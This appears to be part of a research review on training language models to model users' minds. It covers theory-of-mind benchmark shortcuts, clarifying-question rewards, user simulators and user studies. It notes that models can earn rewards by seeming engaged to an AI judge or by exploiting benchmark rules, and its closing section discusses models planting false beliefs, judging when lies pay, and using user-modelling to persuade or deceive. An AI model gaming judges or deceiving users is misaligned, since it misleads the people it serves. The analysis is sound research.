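Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* that the answer to a Hi-ToM question is nearly always the place where the object was when the outermost person in the question left. This rule gives the right answer to 95% of all questions and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones. A model asked where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks the tangerine is can usually answer correctly by finding where it was when Oliver left, ignoring Chloe and Lily.

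Zhong and colleagues audited eight sets of theory-of-mind questions for rules of this kind:

1. They showed a language model a small, varied sample of questions with answers, and asked it to suggest shortcuts.
2. They turned each suggestion into a short program.
3. They ran the program on other questions from the same set.
4. They flagged the set if a program beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation.

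They also checked whether superficial features, such as an option's length, revealed the correct answer. The four sets that failed the audit were Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi. In ExploreToM, for example, 58% of the questions ask about a room, and naming the only or most prominent room in the story answers these correctly 98% of the time. Lu and colleagues had trained only on sets that failed, as had Sarangi and Salam.

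The audit is too strict in places. One of its rules for ToMi is that the answer to a question containing "really" or "now" is the object's last location, but such a question is about a fact, and a model should answer it this way. The Hi-ToM rule is a more serious problem because it lets a model skip the reasoning the questions are meant to test.

Zhong and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 models in three ways: imitation of correct answers, reward for correct answers given immediately, and reward for correct answers given after written reasoning. These are the 7B model's scores; dashes mark combinations they did not report.

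| Trained on | Tested on | Before | Imitation | Reward, no reasoning | Reward, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM (failed audit) | ExploreToM | 62.0% | 95.8% | 96.1% | 94.3% |
| | Hi-ToM | 43.6% | 34.2% | 34.0% | 35.3% |
| OpenToM (passed audit) | OpenToM | 46.4% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 89.1% |
| | ToMATO | 67.5% | 56.8% | – | 70.4% |
| | ExploreToM | 62.0% | 63.5% | – | 71.0% |

Training on ExploreToM led to near-perfect scores on that set with all three methods, but lowered scores on another. With OpenToM, rewarding reasoned answers worked best and was the only method that clearly helped on other sets. Its lead over imitation on OpenToM came almost entirely from second-order questions and questions about attitudes. For example, one attitude question is how Matthew, who loves bananas, feels when Grant moves one away from him. On attitude questions, the model scored 36% before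 training, 76% after reward with reasoning, 65% after imitation, and still 36% after reward without reasoning.

The model that had learned to reason also did better when Zhong and colleagues changed a few words to reverse the answer, such as "like" to "dislike". Its OpenToM score fell from 89% to 81%, while the imitating model's fell from 83% to 66%.

This makes faulty data a good explanation for Sarangi and Salam's failure, since both studies used the same 7B model. But the evidence for transfer is weak. Scores rose only three points on ToMATO, a set of questions about conversations. They rose more on ExploreToM, but that set had failed the audit, so a higher score there may not mean better reasoning. The two training sets also differ in more than their shortcuts, and Zhong and colleagues did not test the resulting models on the same outside set.

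### Whether users notice

In all these tests, the model answers questions about characters in a story, but an assistant has to respond to the person it is talking to. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) took four published methods of raising theory-of-mind scores and tried them in conversation. Two were prompts, one to foresee and reflect and the other to take the person's perspective. The other two trained the model, either to imitate correct answers or with Lu and colleagues' reward method. To adapt the training stories to conversation, the researchers replaced the main character's name with "I". They applied all four methods to Llama 3.1 8B but could not use reward training on GPT-4o, so it received only the other three.

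The methods improved both models' scores on standard theory-of-mind tests, but none reliably improved their work with simulated users on mathematics, physics, code or documents. In simulated counselling, the prompts helped GPT-4o a little, raising its overall score from 7.37 to 7.58 on one set of conversations. Reward training raised Llama's score for listening from 7.15 to 7.33 but lowered its score for ethics from 5.85 to 5.50.

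Gong and colleagues also had 100 people talk to the models about a problem such as a job crisis or academic pressure. In each of three rounds, participants ranked replies from all versions of one model without knowing which was which. They showed no significant preference for any version. The reward-trained Llama ranked first 11% of the time and the original Llama 19%, though their average ranks were almost the same.

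This is the most direct evidence on whether a model that gets better at story questions also gets better with users, and it is discouraging. But the reward training used questions from Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, which failed Zhong and colleagues' audit a month later. A model trained on better questions might do better with people, but neither study tested one.

### Reward for useful questions

Another approach is to reward a model for finding out what it doesn't know. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, trained Mistral 7B, now obsolete, to ask questions before answering everyday requests. One request is how to prepare for a job interview, and one of the invented people who make it is Zara, an astrophysicist who works at a research station in the Andes. The training runs as follows:

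1. GPT-4 reads Zara's profile and writes an ideal reply for her.
2. The model in training sees only the request. It asks up to three questions, and another model answers as Zara.
3. The researchers repeat this conversation ten times, with different questions.
4. They keep the conversation that makes the ideal reply most probable, as judged by the original Mistral model.
5. They train the model to imitate the questions it asked in that conversation, and then start again with the improved model.

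The measure in step 4 is the logarithm of the ideal reply's probability. If one conversation raises it by 5 more than another, the ideal reply is about 148 times as likely after the first. A question therefore raises the measure only if its answer bears on what to say. Asking Zara her favourite colour would probably make no difference to advice about interviews, but asking what field she works in would.

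After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final replies to the original model's in 72% of cases. When the model was trained on questions alone, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. When it was also trained on GPT-4's ideal replies, it made up details about people, because those replies drew on facts that the conversation had not revealed. Training it on its own replies instead avoided both problems.

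Some of the improvement came from the model learning to ask questions that are useful for any user. The researchers also measured how much a conversation with one person helped to predict the ideal reply for another. This rose during training too, though the right person's answers helped more. No real users took part. When two other models played the users, the win rate peaked at 65% with one and 62% with the other.

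### Reward for how the conversation turns out

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, dropped the ideal reply and rewarded each response for what happens afterwards. They had GPT-4o-mini play a user with a goal, such as a particular article to write, and continue the conversation for a few turns after the response. The reward is

average over simulated continuations of (task success − length cost + engagement)

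Task success is measured by comparing the final result with a reference, such as the original article. The length penalty grows with the amount of text in the conversation, up to a maximum of 1. Another AI model scores engagement from 0 to 1.

Suppose an assistant can either answer an unclear request immediately or ask a question first. In this made-up example, simulated conversations that begin with an answer average 0.4 for success and 0.3 for engagement, minus a length penalty of 0.5, for a total of 0.2. Those that begin with a question average 0.7 for success and 0.7 for engagement, minus a penalty of 0.4, for a total of 1.0. Asking scores higher, although a judge who saw only the next message might prefer the answer. Half of the advantage comes from the engagement score, so a model could also raise its total by seeming involved.

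In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original Llama 3.1 8B wrote one immediately, but assumed the user also wanted everything in lower case and common words deleted. CollabLLM first asked what the user wanted, then produced code that passed every test. A judge scoring only the first response for helpfulness preferred Llama's, but CollabLLM's scored much higher on the reward based on later turns.

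The version of CollabLLM that scored highest for engagement used DPO, the same method that made questions less frequent in Shaikh and colleagues' experiment. Preference training can therefore encourage questions if the preferences reflect how the conversation turns out. This version raised the original Llama's accuracy on multi-turn mathematics problems from 11.0% to 16.5% and its pass rate for code from 9.3% to 13.0%. Prompting Llama to ask questions raised accuracy only to 12.5% and the pass rate only to 11.0%.

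CollabLLM also helped human users. Wu and colleagues had 201 crowdworkers each write a document with one of three assistants. Compared with the original Llama, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. Fifty-seven percent of CollabLLM's users rated their document very good, compared with 39% of Llama's. Some CollabLLM users complained that it asked for information they had already given.

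A test on questions about short passages suggests that CollabLLM learned to ask for clarification more often without becoming much better at judging when to. It did so for 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also for 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

### Who plays the user

Simulated users may not behave like real ones. A language model playing a user tends to be cooperative and write well-organised sentences, while people leave things out, rephrase confusingly and get annoyed. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They trained copies of a 3B Qwen2.5 assistant, with AI judges scoring whole conversations, and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a model told to play a user, and another was the same model after further training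 on what real people had written to ChatGPT.

They then had 283 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-player, against the original | 50.6% |
| Trained with the realistic simulator, against the original | 58.1% |
| Trained with the realistic simulator, against trained with the role-player | 57.3% |

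Training with the role-player gave people no detectable benefit, even though it had greatly raised the assistant's scores in simulation. The assistant trained with the role-player and the one trained with the realistic simulator both scored about 89 out of 100 when the role-player acted as the user. When the realistic simulator acted as the user, they scored 73 and 83 respectively. Using a larger model as the realistic simulator brought a significant improvement, but using one as the role-player did not.

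CollabLLM also learned from a role-player, yet its users were more satisfied. Several differences between the studies could explain this. CollabLLM's reward included success at the task, and its underlying model was larger. Its users also rated whole conversations, while Suh and colleagues' participants chose between single replies, which may put an assistant that asks questions at a disadvantage.

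### Training a model to behave like a person

If assistants learn more from realistic users, better user simulators could help train them. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, trained an 8B Qwen3 model called DITTO to imitate people on ten tasks. They argue that a single number is a poor guide to social behaviour, because a model can't learn from a score of 0.6 that it was too polite. An AI judge therefore gives each attempt a score and a written critique, and the model tries again with the critique in its prompt. Training makes the better attempts more likely. It also treats the second attempt as if the model had written it without the critique, so that the model learns to do without one.

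Training raised DITTO's average score from 0.53 to 0.73. A copy trained on scores without critiques reached 0.68, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.66. DITTO's gains on theory-of-mind questions are hard to interpret because all three question sets (FANToM, Hi-ToM and ToMi) failed Zhong and colleagues' audit. On two of these sets, training with critiques was also little better than training on scores alone.

In another task, closer to what an assistant needs, the model reads a mathematics question and a description of a pupil's misconception, then picks the wrong answer the pupil would give. DITTO got 56% right, up from 46% before training, while the copy trained on scores alone got 58%. As with Centaur, training on what people do improved the model's predictions, in this case of their mistakes. Predicting mistakes would help an assistant explain atrial fibrillation to someone who thinks it is a heart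 attack. But Sun and colleagues tested only 100 examples of most tasks, had AI judges score the open-ended ones, and did not use DITTO to train an assistant or test it with users.

### What each reward encourages

A model can earn each of these rewards partly by other means than understanding a person.

| Training | What earns reward | Another way to earn it | Results with people |
|---|---|---|---|
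| Theory-of-mind questions (Lu and colleagues) | Saying correctly what a character believes | A rule that fits the stories | No significant preference among 100 people |
| STaR-GATE | Questions that make an ideal reply more likely | Questions that are useful whoever is asking | Not tested |
| CollabLLM | Simulated conversations that end well | Seeming engaged to an AI judge | Higher satisfaction among 201 people |
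| Realistic simulator (Suh and colleagues) | Conversations that AI judges score highly | Suiting the judges' tastes | Won 58% of choices among 283 people |
| DITTO | Imitations that match a person or satisfy an AI judge | Copying how people write | Not tested |

Only the two methods that reward whole conversations have shown a benefit to users. In both user studies, people were writing documents, a task in which an assistant can do well by asking about tone and audience. Neither study measured whether the assistant had a more accurate idea of what its users knew or felt, so the training may have improved its help with writing without improving its perspective-taking.

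### The same skill in persuasion and deception

Training that makes a model better at predicting people can also make it better at misleading them. Zhong and colleagues warn that others could misuse research like theirs to build persuasive systems or deceptive agents. They did not test this, but earlier experiments make it plausible. In Slater and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 planted false beliefs by controlling what characters saw, and in Ackerman's game, reasoning helped models judge when a lie would benefit them.

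Some of the training is already close to practice in persuasion. In one of DITTO's scenarios, the model plays a seller who needs $17.30 from a buyer, Samuel, who offers less. An early critique was that the model was dismissive and never found terms Samuel might accept. A later one was that it still hadn't established whether he objected to the price, the form of the deal or its complexity. Fixing these faults would help the model both understand Samuel and persuade him to pay.

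The negotiation tasks also measured whether the model kept its character's secrets. Training on a single overall score made it worse at this, while training with written critiques largely prevented the decline. Sun and colleagues count this as a gain in safety, since an assistant should not leak private information. But a dishonest seller also needs this skill to decide what to hide from a buyer.

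The risk of such training may depend on whose goals the reward serves. CollabLLM gets a higher reward when the simulated user gets what they wanted, so its training does little to encourage manipulation, whereas DITTO's negotiator gets a higher reward when its own character gets what it wants. But any model that has learned to draw out what people want could use the answers against them if an operator told it to. None of these studies measured whether training made its model more likely to deceive or better at it.
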